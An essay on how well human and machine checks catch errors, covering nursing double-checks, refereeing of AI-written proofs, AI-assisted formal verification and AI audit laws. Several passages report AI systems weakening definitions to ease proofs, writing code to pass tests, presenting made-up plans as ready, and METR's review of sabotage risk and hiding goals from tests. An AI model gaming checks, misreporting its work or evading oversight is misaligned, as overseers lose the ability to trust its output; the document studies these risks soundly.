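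The policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1%). For 92.5% they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Doses with a second check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without one had 71. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the researchers found no statistically significant effect. The results were compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error with a second check to 21% higher odds.

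The range is wide because only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, since the nurses did so few. But the checks took an estimated 133 nurse-hours a day, and almost none had the independence that the policy was supposed to guarantee. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the practical reasons nurses don't follow such policies.

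Nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check on another 1,577 doses, mostly of less risky medicines. They asked for one on 416 doses, which had 29 errors per 100 compared with 37 for the rest, a significant difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask. Perhaps a check works better when someone asks for it because they are unsure, though the nurses who asked may simply have been more careful.

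*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, rated only three as good. Two of those looked at whether double-checking reduced errors, and only one found a significant benefit. The largest trial in the review, on a geriatric unit, reported 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a drop of 29%. But the trial counted errors from charts and voluntary incident reports. The observers in Sydney, who watched nurses at work, found more than 200 times as many errors per dose. The patients and definitions of error differed, but a gap that large suggests an organisation's own records are a very poor guide to how many errors its checks miss.

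The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agrees that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. Simulations give this position some support. At a UK children's hospital, 21 nurses prepared medicines both alone and in pairs, in scenarios with problems that an investigator had built in, such as a drug the patient should not have. Nurses working alone found 49 of 76 problems, or 64%, and pairs found 37 of 42, or 88%. If a second nurse caught 64% of whatever the first missed, a pair would find

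1 − 0.36² = 87%,

which is almost exactly what happened. The experiment was small, and the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that a second nurse can add roughly what independence predicts when the pair actually checks.

In another simulation in the systematic review, 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses used either a single or a double check, assigned at random. Of those using a single check, 9% caught a wrong dose, compared with 33% of those using a double check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. The benefit looks larger than it would be if the two checks were independent, but the two groups handled different drugs. The double-check group had insulin, which nurses may be more wary of anyway.

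Pairs of checkers can still miss errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although nurses could have intercepted them at the double check. A checklist might have helped in 15 of these cases, but in the other 14 the nurses checked the step that had gone wrong and did not notice the mistake.

People may also spot hazards fairly well and still skip most of the second check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted mistakes, hospital staff identified or avoided a median of six of eight hazards but performed a median of only one of the seven double-check items.

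### Relying on the other reviewer

When two people check the same work, each may put in less effort because the other will also look. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* mentions this effect, called diffusion of responsibility, as one objection to double-checking. The 2019 systematic review adds that checking can become automatic and that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one. Researchers observed this deference in one of the simulations.

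It takes a fairly large drop in effort to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 30% of defects. Two independent reviewers catch 30% between them if each catches a share c, where

1 − (1 − c)² = 0.3, so c ≈ 0.16.

If each reviewer becomes about half as effective, the second adds nothing. With a smaller drop, to 25% each, the pair would still catch 44% of errors. Most of the evidence for diffusion of responsibility in hospitals comes from interviews and similar studies, which don't show how large the drop usually is.

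An editor could avoid the problem by dividing the work. For a formal statement, one reviewer might compare its definitions with the standard ones while another looks for a useless program that satisfies it. Each would know that nobody else was covering their part. But each part would get only one check, so on these figures dividing the work is worthwhile only if sharing the whole task would make reviewers about half as effective, or if concentrating on one part makes them much better at it. It may be simpler to have both reviewers check everything and submit separate reports, without telling either about the other.

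### When a machine gives the first answer

A nurse doing a primed check hears the answer from a colleague, and someone checking a machine-produced proof may similarly get it from a machine, for instance in an AI system's report that the formal statement matches the requirement. Automation bias would then act much like priming, because the person would look for reasons to agree.

The Sydney figures are weak evidence of this. When nurses used an electronic medication system instead of paper charts, the odds that they would do a required second check were 28% lower, and the odds that they would do an optional one were about half as high. They may have trusted the system to prevent mistakes, or it may have been harder for two people to work from a screen. The figures can't separate these explanations.

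A controlled experiment could measure how much a clean result from an AI checker biases human reviewers. Researchers would give the same faulty proofs to two groups of reviewers, tell only one group that the checker had found nothing wrong, and compare the groups' catch rates. The set would also have to include plenty of sound proofs, or the reviewers would soon learn to distrust the checker.

The size of the bias affects how many defects the human check catches. Suppose an AI checker catches 12 of the 20 defects in the earlier example, leaving eight. If a person would catch 30% of those without seeing the checker's report, 5.6 would remain on average. If seeing the report cuts that catch rate to 10%, 7.2 would remain, so the human check would remove less than one defect from nearly 1,000 proofs.

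AI systems have also made it harder to judge a proof by how it reads. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal." This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but referees who treated clumsy writing as a warning will presumably catch fewer errors without it.

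### Mathematicians grading AI-written proofs

In the First Proof exercise, mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but not yet published, and AI systems try to solve them. The first round, described in *First Proof* (2026), had no formal grading scheme. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 solutions from four AI systems. The solutions were in ordinary mathematical prose, so no kernel had checked them. Two or three referees assessed each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one decision per solution.

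The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions. A solution needing minor revisions passed if the referee trusted a mathematician to make the fix without another review. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. So 22 of the 39, or 56%, failed.

With so many bad proofs, a weak check would help very little. If referees had caught only 30% of the 22 bad proofs, about 15 would have passed along with the 17 good ones, and nearly half of the passed proofs would have been bad. Even if referees had caught 90%, about one in nine of the passed proofs would have been bad.

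The editors' summaries mention some disagreements between referees but don't give enough information to calculate an overall rate. For one solution to the first problem, one referee asked for minor revisions and another found nothing to correct. The referees of a solution to the eighth problem debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The solution relied on a claim that it wrongly presented as a known result. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

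The summaries describe no solution that one referee would have passed and another would have failed. This is reassuring, but the referees may have influenced each other. They were told to make their own judgements, but they worked at the same two-day meeting and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics. Even if they judged independently, they could all have missed the same error.

The referees caught some subtle errors. One solution to the fifth problem cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a negligible set. The whole difficulty of the problem was in that gap, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. One solution to the fourth problem quoted a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem.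 All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. A reader who trusted the citation would have found the argument short and valid.

The referees often saw AI systems handle the routine parts of a proof carefully and pass quickly over the hardest step. Checking a long proof by sampling pages at random is therefore unreliable, since most of the pages would look excellent.

First Proof shows how often the AI systems failed, but not how many errors the referees missed, because nobody had planted any. Checking was also easier than it would be for a new result, because a mathematician had already solved each problem. The referees knew whether each statement was true and could see where the difficulty was, which made it easy to reject two solutions that tried to prove something false.

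*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports as an answer key for testing AI proof-checkers. The test covers 16 selected proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 errors between them. The reports are a reasonable key because there is no better one, but if an AI checker found a real error that every referee had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm.

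### How far the figures apply to proofs

The BMJ's 30% comes from medical reviewers, who have to consider a trial's design, statistics and conclusions, and usually cannot recompute anything. It is not an estimate for mathematicians checking a formal statement, who have only a few lines and some definitions to read and can test them on small examples. The nearest figure for that task comes from the human review in *AuXSpec*, which found 12 of the 14 specification errors that eventually came to light, or 86%. At that rate, about three of the 20 defects would remain. The true detection rate may well be lower, because the 14 don't include errors that nobody found.

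Mathematicians can also return to a proof for years, while a nurse has a few minutes and a patient waiting. More time doesn't guarantee success, since the Kepler referees worked for four years and still missed a gap. If a company gave one engineer 50 specifications to check before a release, this advantage could disappear, and the hospital results would then be a better guide than First Proof to how many errors the engineer would catch.

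The arithmetic of overlapping misses applies to any kind of check. The finding that people turn independent checks into primed ones probably does too, because asking a colleague what they found takes less effort than starting from the beginning.

### Measuring a reviewer's catch rate

An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting faults in its work, instead of borrowing a figure from nurses or medical reviewers. Airports do this in baggage screening, where software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it.

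Faults in formal statements are easy to plant. For example, someone could delete the permutation requirement from a correct sorting specification, then attach a program that returns an empty list and a proof that it meets the altered specification. Lean would accept the proof. A second person should confirm that each change is a fault, since some edits leave the meaning intact. The organisation also needs a reliable list of the planted faults so that it can remove them all before anyone uses the work.

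A handful of planted faults is too small a sample to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches six out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 12% to 54%. With 60 out of 200, it narrows to about 24% to 37%. Small teams would have to combine results from several reviewers or collect them over a long period.

Planted faults also measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant. A missing clause is an obvious choice, an unrealistic assumption about how aircraft fly much less so, and real failures often come from assumptions that nobody had questioned. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know about the test. That is welcome if the planting is permanent, but it means a one-off test overstates how many faults reviewers normally catch.

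Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number of faults in a proof without planting any, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose each finds six faults, and two of these are the same. The second reviewer then found two of the first one's six, or a third. If the second reviewer also found a third of all the faults, there are about 18. The two have found ten between them, so about eight remain.

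This estimate works only if all the defects are about equally hard to find. In the earlier example with ten easy defects and ten that nobody could see, each reviewer would find six of the easy ones, with an average overlap of 3.6. The estimated total would be 6 × 6 / 3.6 = 10 defects. Together the two reviewers would have found 8.4, so the organisation would think only 1.6 remained, when the true figure was 11.6.

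## What people still check in AI-written software with proofs

People may be able to read only a tiny part of a proof that an AI system writes about software. Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, had Claude prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines and that Rocq checked them. Nobody will read those lines, but people can still check what Claude proved and what it assumed, including a simulated version of Linux.

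Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). In the same post, language models proved four properties of a small program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make formal verification mainstream. Investors seem to agree, but Inc. Russia reports that large technology companies are still cautious because of the cost and the delays.

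### From requirement to release

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the ideal workflow. A language model writes a program and a proof, a proof assistant checks the proof, and a compiler that has itself been proved correct produces the finished software. Users then need to trust only the specification and the proof checker, but real projects require people to make more decisions.

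| Step | Who does the work | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | People | What the software should do |
| Specification | People, or an AI system that people supervise | Whether it matches the requirement, and whether its assumptions are realistic |
| Code | An AI system | Nothing that the specification covers |
| Proof | An AI system | Nothing about the steps, though a person may redirect a stuck attempt |
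| Machine check | A proof checker | Which axioms and which checkers to accept |
| Finished program | A compiler, which adds code that has no proof | What the proof leaves out, and how to test it |
| Release | The approver | Whether to use the program |

The lean-zip project went through most of these steps. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

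decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

As with the sorting specification, a reader can check the equation by asking what bad program would satisfy it. One example is a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that does the same. The tests rule this out, because such a pair could not read a real zlib file. The equation also doesn't specify what happens to a file that some other program made, perhaps an attacker's.

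People also need to check the size limit. De Moura explains that it came from the way Claude built the proof and that a human engineer would probably remove it. But a slide in his March talk, *Lean* (2026), describes the code as proved "For every possible input", even though the proof does not cover a two-gigabyte file.

### A fault beneath the proof

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who reported the Collatz fault three months later, had Claude attack lean-zip. His post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that he first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. For about 19 hours, Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs. They found no memory faults in the verified code in more than 105 million runs.

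They found two faults outside it. The serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on while they run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, but it calculated the total as a 64-bit number. A ZIP file only 156 bytes long could claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps round to 23. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read a vastly larger amount into them. Metz, in a New York Times article on software verification, explains that attackers can use this kind of overflow to break in. Every version of Lean up to that point had the fault. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April, record a fix that produces an out-of-memory error instead.

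The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which used the size in a file's header without comparing it with the actual file. No theorem covered that code. A reviewer could have found this gap without understanding any proof, by listing the parts of the program and marking the ones without theorems.

Reading the theorems would not have revealed the fault in the runtime, so users have to trust the runtime as well as the specification and the proof checker, at least until the runtime has a proof too.

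The result is still good evidence for verification. Gopinathan gave an AI system every chance to break the proved code, and it failed.

### Succinct's experiment with Claude

Succinct makes systems that let one computer prove to another that it has done a calculation correctly. Its tool VEIL makes these proofs zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about private data. Dalal explains in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL depended on about 30 pages of mathematics that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The company had Claude formalise the main theorems in Lean. This took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalising a proof by hand often takes ten times as long.

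People spent most of their effort on the definitions and theorem statements, which needed careful review over dozens of drafts. Claude could not work out how to formalise the notion of an interactive protocol, so people designed that part. Dalal says that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The team still found its review much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

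The formalisation exposed an error in the paper. Succinct had claimed that one protocol was *perfectly* zero-knowledge against a verifier who follows the rules, meaning that someone without the secret could produce fake conversations with exactly the same probabilities as real ones. The protocol was only *statistically* zero-knowledge, meaning that the probabilities can differ by a negligible amount. Dalal adds that the difference does not matter for practical implementations.

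A machine check is good at catching claims that are too strong, because their proofs fail, but it doesn't catch claims that are too weak, because those are easier to prove. For example, Claude sometimes defined a cheating opponent who knew less at a given stage than a real attacker would. A protocol may well resist this weaker opponent, and Lean would accept the proof. Claude also swapped "for every" and "there exists" in some definitions, which is like confusing "every lock has a key" with "one key opens every lock".

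The team found most of these problems only after Claude built a web page showing each Lean statement beside its English version. Dalal now recommends that people write the definitions and statements themselves and leave only the proofs to the model.

Anthropic and Theorem did the opposite and had Claude turn existing fuzz tests into specifications. That is reasonable for a property as simple as not crashing, but Dalal's advice seems better for more complex properties. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, have warned that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security.

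Succinct's proof is about the paper's theorems, so somebody still has to check that the company's software does what the paper describes.

### Whether a specification is easier to read than code

De Moura argues that specifications are easier to write than optimised code. The case for having people review only the specification depends on specifications also being easier to read, which does not necessarily follow.

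ImperialViolet's four properties are a good test. They concern a function that builds a table for decompressing files in the Zstandard format. The decoder moves between numbered states, each of which stands for a symbol. In each state it reads a set number of bits, adds a starting number and gets the number of the next state. The theorem is that, if the function produces a table, then:

1. The table has the right number of states.
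2. Each symbol has as many states as its probability calls for.
3. Every move leads to a state that exists.
4. For each symbol that can occur and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

In the blog's 16-state example, the symbol B has five states. They lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, which cover all 16 states without overlapping, as the fourth property requires.

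The English takes a few minutes to understand, and the Lean version takes most people much longer. Even then, a reviewer can easily miss what the theorem allows and mistake it for a full specification. A function that never produces a table satisfies it, because all four properties depend on there being a table. A function that swaps two of B's ranges, so that the state meant to lead to 0–1 leads to 2–3 and the other way round, also satisfies it, but the decoder would misread files from a standard compressor. The blog's author wanted to guarantee what a fast decoder relies on, and separately tested the function against the three sample tables in the official description of Zstandard.

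Specifications can also be cluttered. zkSecurity gives one for a routine that adds two 256-bit numbers. It lists the contents of five registers and two memory locations before and after the routine runs, and the author has to point out that the important change is from `b` to `a + b`. But finding `a + b` there is surely easier than following the carries through 120 bytes of machine code.

The claim therefore holds best when the intended behaviour is much simpler than the program. To achieve this, De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. The reviewer still reads code, but only the simple version.

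The advantage shrinks when most of the difficulty is in the definitions, as it was for VEIL. A specification may even be harder to review than code of the same length. A reviewer can see what a program does by reading its code, but has to imagine all the bad programs a specification would allow.

These examples come from people describing their own projects, so we can't tell from them how large the advantage is. To measure it fairly, researchers could put the same misunderstanding of a requirement into a program and its specification, give the code to one group of reviewers and the specification to another, and count how many in each group notice the mistake within an hour.

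### A builder, a verifier and a person who decides

*Who Verifies the Builder?*, from October 2026, proposes a way to organise all this checking. An AI system called the builder writes the software, and another called the verifier gathers evidence about it. A person approves in advance what the verifier must demonstrate, and afterwards decides whether the evidence justifies a release. The evidence is mostly tests, though the paper allows a formal proof to replace them where a guarantee is critical. The design has five principles:

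1. The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence.
2. The builder sees examples of failures but not the verifier's tests, so it can't write code just to pass them.
3. The verifier prepares its first tests from the specification, before it sees the code.
4. The verifier reports faults but doesn't repair them, because a verifier that repairs the code becomes a second builder.
5. The final report lists what remains unverified, and a person makes the release decision.

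The paper adapts the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 to AI systems. Technical independence means that the verifier does not share the builder's conversation or reasoning, and may be a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's software must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. Financial independence becomes independence of incentives, so nobody should reward the verifier when the builder's work passes.

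The person reads a document called a Verification Contract instead of the code. In the paper's example, the requirement is that users can read only their own documents. The contract explicitly applies this rule to documents reached through search or export, and requires tests that fail whenever someone deliberately breaks the access checks. It also records as an open question whether an administrator may read everything.

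The paper tests the part of this design that involves machines, using 46 small faulty changes to three working services to measure how many faults each set of tests would detect. The builder's own tests caught 85% on average. A verifier using the same model in a fresh conversation caught 95%. A verifier using another company's model caught 85% and did no better than the same-model verifier on any single fault. Only one pair of models was compared, so the other company's model may have been weaker at the task.

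The test gate also blocked correct programs. All 15 that the builder wrote were correct, but the same-model verifier's tests blocked 14 of them. The main cause was the researchers' own testing software, which ran some tests incorrectly so that they failed on every program. In one case the builder correctly objected that the tests were broken. After the researchers fixed the software, the tests would still have blocked eight correct programs. An approver who saw only the word "block" could not have told that the program was correct.

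The verifier also helped find gaps in the requirements. The researchers had left five points vague in one specification, and the same-model verifier flagged two of them in most runs when it started from the specification. But no AI system flagged the open question in the paper's own example, whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

No people took part in the experiment, so nobody wrote or read a contract or a final report. The paper says a study with users is still needed. In its design, the same human role also approves the contract and decides whether to release the software. The design separates the machine's finding from the approval, but someone who had approved a bad contract would later judge the evidence against that same contract. Aviation's rules on independence suggest giving the contract to a second person.

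### Where the check and the release decision merge

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides an engineering job into small units and chooses a rule for each. In the test case, an analysis of part of an aircraft wing, an AI system wrote a program that generates the part's shape. The program passed all 23 automatic checks, which counted as approval for that unit, and went straight into the analysis.

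Tan treated the strength of the part differently. Engineers calculate stress by dividing a part into small pieces, then repeat the calculation with smaller pieces to see whether the answer stops changing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that they had stopped changing did not meet a standard set in advance. The framework did not count them as a pass, so it referred the question to an engineer.

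This is a sensible division, since a computer can measure a shape but can't decide what to do about doubtful evidence. Tan acknowledges the risk that the approved checks don't match the requirement. If someone forgot to include a dimension, the automatic step would accept a part even if that dimension was wrong.

*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) puts the main human approval at the start. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier sends proof obligations to an automatic solver. Claude reads a published algorithm, rewrites it as pseudocode and drafts a contract, which states what must be true before and after the program runs. Once a person has reviewed and approved both, software locks the contract and every definition it depends on.

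Locking the definitions stops Claude from weakening one to make the proof easier while leaving the contract unchanged. Pollack wanted auditors to read the same set of definitions. Before attempting a proof, Claude tests the contract on random inputs, and other checks stop it from adding unproved assumptions later. The team has verified 37 algorithms this way, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny.

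The workflow ends when Claude stores the results, so it doesn't cover the decision to use a program. People who approve the contract are agreeing on what the proof must show, not on whether anyone should rely on the program. None of the ten steps includes a new human check of the finished work, and a company in a hurry could easily treat the early approval as permission to release whatever passes.

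İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, deliberately combines the check with the approval. The task is to work out from a written requirement which sensor to use and whether its signal counts as positive or negative. A mistake can make a machine push further in the wrong direction instead of correcting itself. A small language model suggests answers, and a program with fixed rules releases a plan only if the sensor and the sign both follow from the text.

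On 22 tasks with no correct answer, the model presented a made-up plan as ready 21 times, and the program rejected all 21. None of the 83 plans the program released in the main test was wrong, though one of 146 was wrong in a later test.

The weak point was the program's reliance on users' answers. When the text leaves out a fact, the program asks the user for it and cannot independently check the reply. When İşcan deliberately supplied wrong answers, the program released a plan in 169 of 431 cases (39%). A separate approver might have compared the answers with the machine itself.

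| Design | What people settle first | What a pass confers | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Verifies the Builder?* | The Verification Contract | A recommendation | A person |
| Tan, for the part's shape | The 23 checks | Entry to the next stage of analysis | The automatic check, for that stage only |
| Wesselink and colleagues | The pseudocode and the contract | A verified program | Someone outside the workflow |
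| İşcan | The rules, and any missing facts | Release | The program |

Treating a passed check as approval to release works reasonably well for a narrow step where a computer can test everything that matters, but it is much riskier when the result depends on a fact that only a person can supply.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to get far more ambitious guarantees, about what an AI system would do in the world. Their approach combined a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that would produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. They described weaker and stronger versions of each part and did not insist on perfection.

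Critics such as Andrew Dickson objected that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the world unless the model is accurate, and that nobody can model human bodies or societies well enough. This objection seems right for the most ambitious goals, but it is much weaker for software, where engineers can describe a programming language or a processor almost completely. Even so, the lean-zip proof depended on a runtime that nobody had verified.

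The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed a research programme along these lines, led by Dalrymple. But the successes of 2026 concern narrower claims, for example that a library doesn't crash or that an algorithm meets its contract.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) also narrows the goal. In its design, an AI system returns each answer with a proof that the answer follows published rules, such as those for calculating a tax bill. Independent programs check the proof. The organisation using the answer then records a commitment to it in a permanent log, acts on it, and reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

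A human check may therefore come after the decision, or not at all. Avni and colleagues exclude the correctness of the rules from their scope. If a tax authority left an exemption out of its formal rules, every checker would accept a bill that wrongly ignored the exemption, and the log would show that everyone had followed the procedure.

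## What outside checks permit under AI law

Few AI laws deal specifically with proofs. A company that had proved something about its AI system would usually have to offer the proof as evidence in a broader check, such as an audit of its safety procedures. The legal effect would depend on who did the check, what they could see, and what consequences the rules attached to a good or bad finding. The EU, California and Illinois have settled these points differently. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviews Anthropic's risk reports, though no law requires it.

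### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by comparing their faces with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum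 if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border guards are among the most likely users.

This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

If either person declines to confirm the match, the organisation may not act on it, but two confirmations don't oblige it to act. An earlier check in the Act comes closer to granting permission. A provider can't put a high-risk system on the EU market until it has passed a conformity assessment, and for some biometric systems an outside body must carry out the assessment.

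Checking "separately" may require little independence. According to the Act's preamble, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. Both will normally have seen the machine's suggestion first, so their checks will be primed, like most of the nurses' checks in Sydney. If the second person just follows the first, the log will still contain two confirmations. Even when the rule works, it also leads to correct matches being rejected. If each person wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, the organisation loses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its correct matches.

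### California's voluntary audits

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, and the Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary.

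A favourable audit does not give the developer immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording applies whatever the audit found, so a claimant could presumably use a critical audit against the developer.

Earlier drafts gave developers much more legal protection. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists the dates of the amendments. The draft of 26 March 2025 made certification by a state-designated private body an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim by showing that its system was certified when the injury occurred. On 1 May 2025 legislators weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A Senate committee held the bill later that month, and the presumption was gone when the bill returned on 5 January 2026.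 The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit, as the source of the bill.

Suppose a patient sues because an AI system gave dangerous medical advice, and can show that the developer ignored warnings about it. Under the March 2025 draft, the certificate would have been a defence despite the warnings. Under the May draft, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful, but the patient could have used the warnings to prove otherwise. Under the enacted law, the court considers the audit and the warnings together, without assuming that the developer was careful.

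The audit also became narrower. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a draft from mid-2026 had two tiers of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The enacted law has neither tier. It defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find all of these in order without testing whether the model is dangerous.

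Under a companion law, AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits from 1 January 2029. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the auditor to give the developer a signed report that lists what the audit did not assess and any serious gaps in access. This is useful because it lets an auditor report an incomplete check honestly. But the law gives auditors no right to see anything, doesn't require anyone to publish the report, and gives the audited developer no legal protection. Registration also doesn't count as a state endorsement of the auditor.

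Both laws have rules on independence, some of which legislators loosened during drafting. Under AB 1405, auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, as the developer's employee, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could join the developer as soon as the audit ends. A draft of SB 813 said that a verification organisation could have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company it assessed. The enacted criteria still exclude operational and management dependence, but they let the developer pay the organisation at market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

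### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois made audits compulsory in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the main laws on which SB 315 was modeled, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't require audits.

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

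The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main requirements, explains any serious deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to a state agency and the attorney general. Outsiders will therefore learn more from an Illinois audit than from a California one.

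The Act's provisions on audits and penalties don't block a release after a bad audit report. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $1 billion takes in $1 million about every nine hours, so bad publicity might well cost it more than the penalty. A good report doesn't protect the developer from other claims, because the Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

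From 1 January 2027, the Act bars large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer doesn't need a clean audit to release a model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes autonomously. METR examines the argument and publishes its opinion.

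METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR had no power to require access, revisions or disclosure, but Anthropic gave it an unredacted report and internal evidence, and let it interview key employees. An earlier version of the review raised six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version raised three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR also persuaded Anthropic to say more publicly about some of the redacted material.

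The next review reached a similar conclusion but was more critical. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found significant problems in the reasoning behind that conclusion. To argue that there was a limit on what the model could do on its own, Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR was also unsure about the claim that the model very probably couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

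Anthropic privately told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments. Knowing only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not reveal these details.

METR has been fairly clear about what its agreement with the sabotage reports doesn't imply. It distinguishes this kind of review from a holistic assessment, in which it would build its own case for or against a model's safety instead of judging the developer's. The reports don't cover other dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, so METR's agreement doesn't cover them either. METR also did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave each piece of privately shared information out of the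 report.

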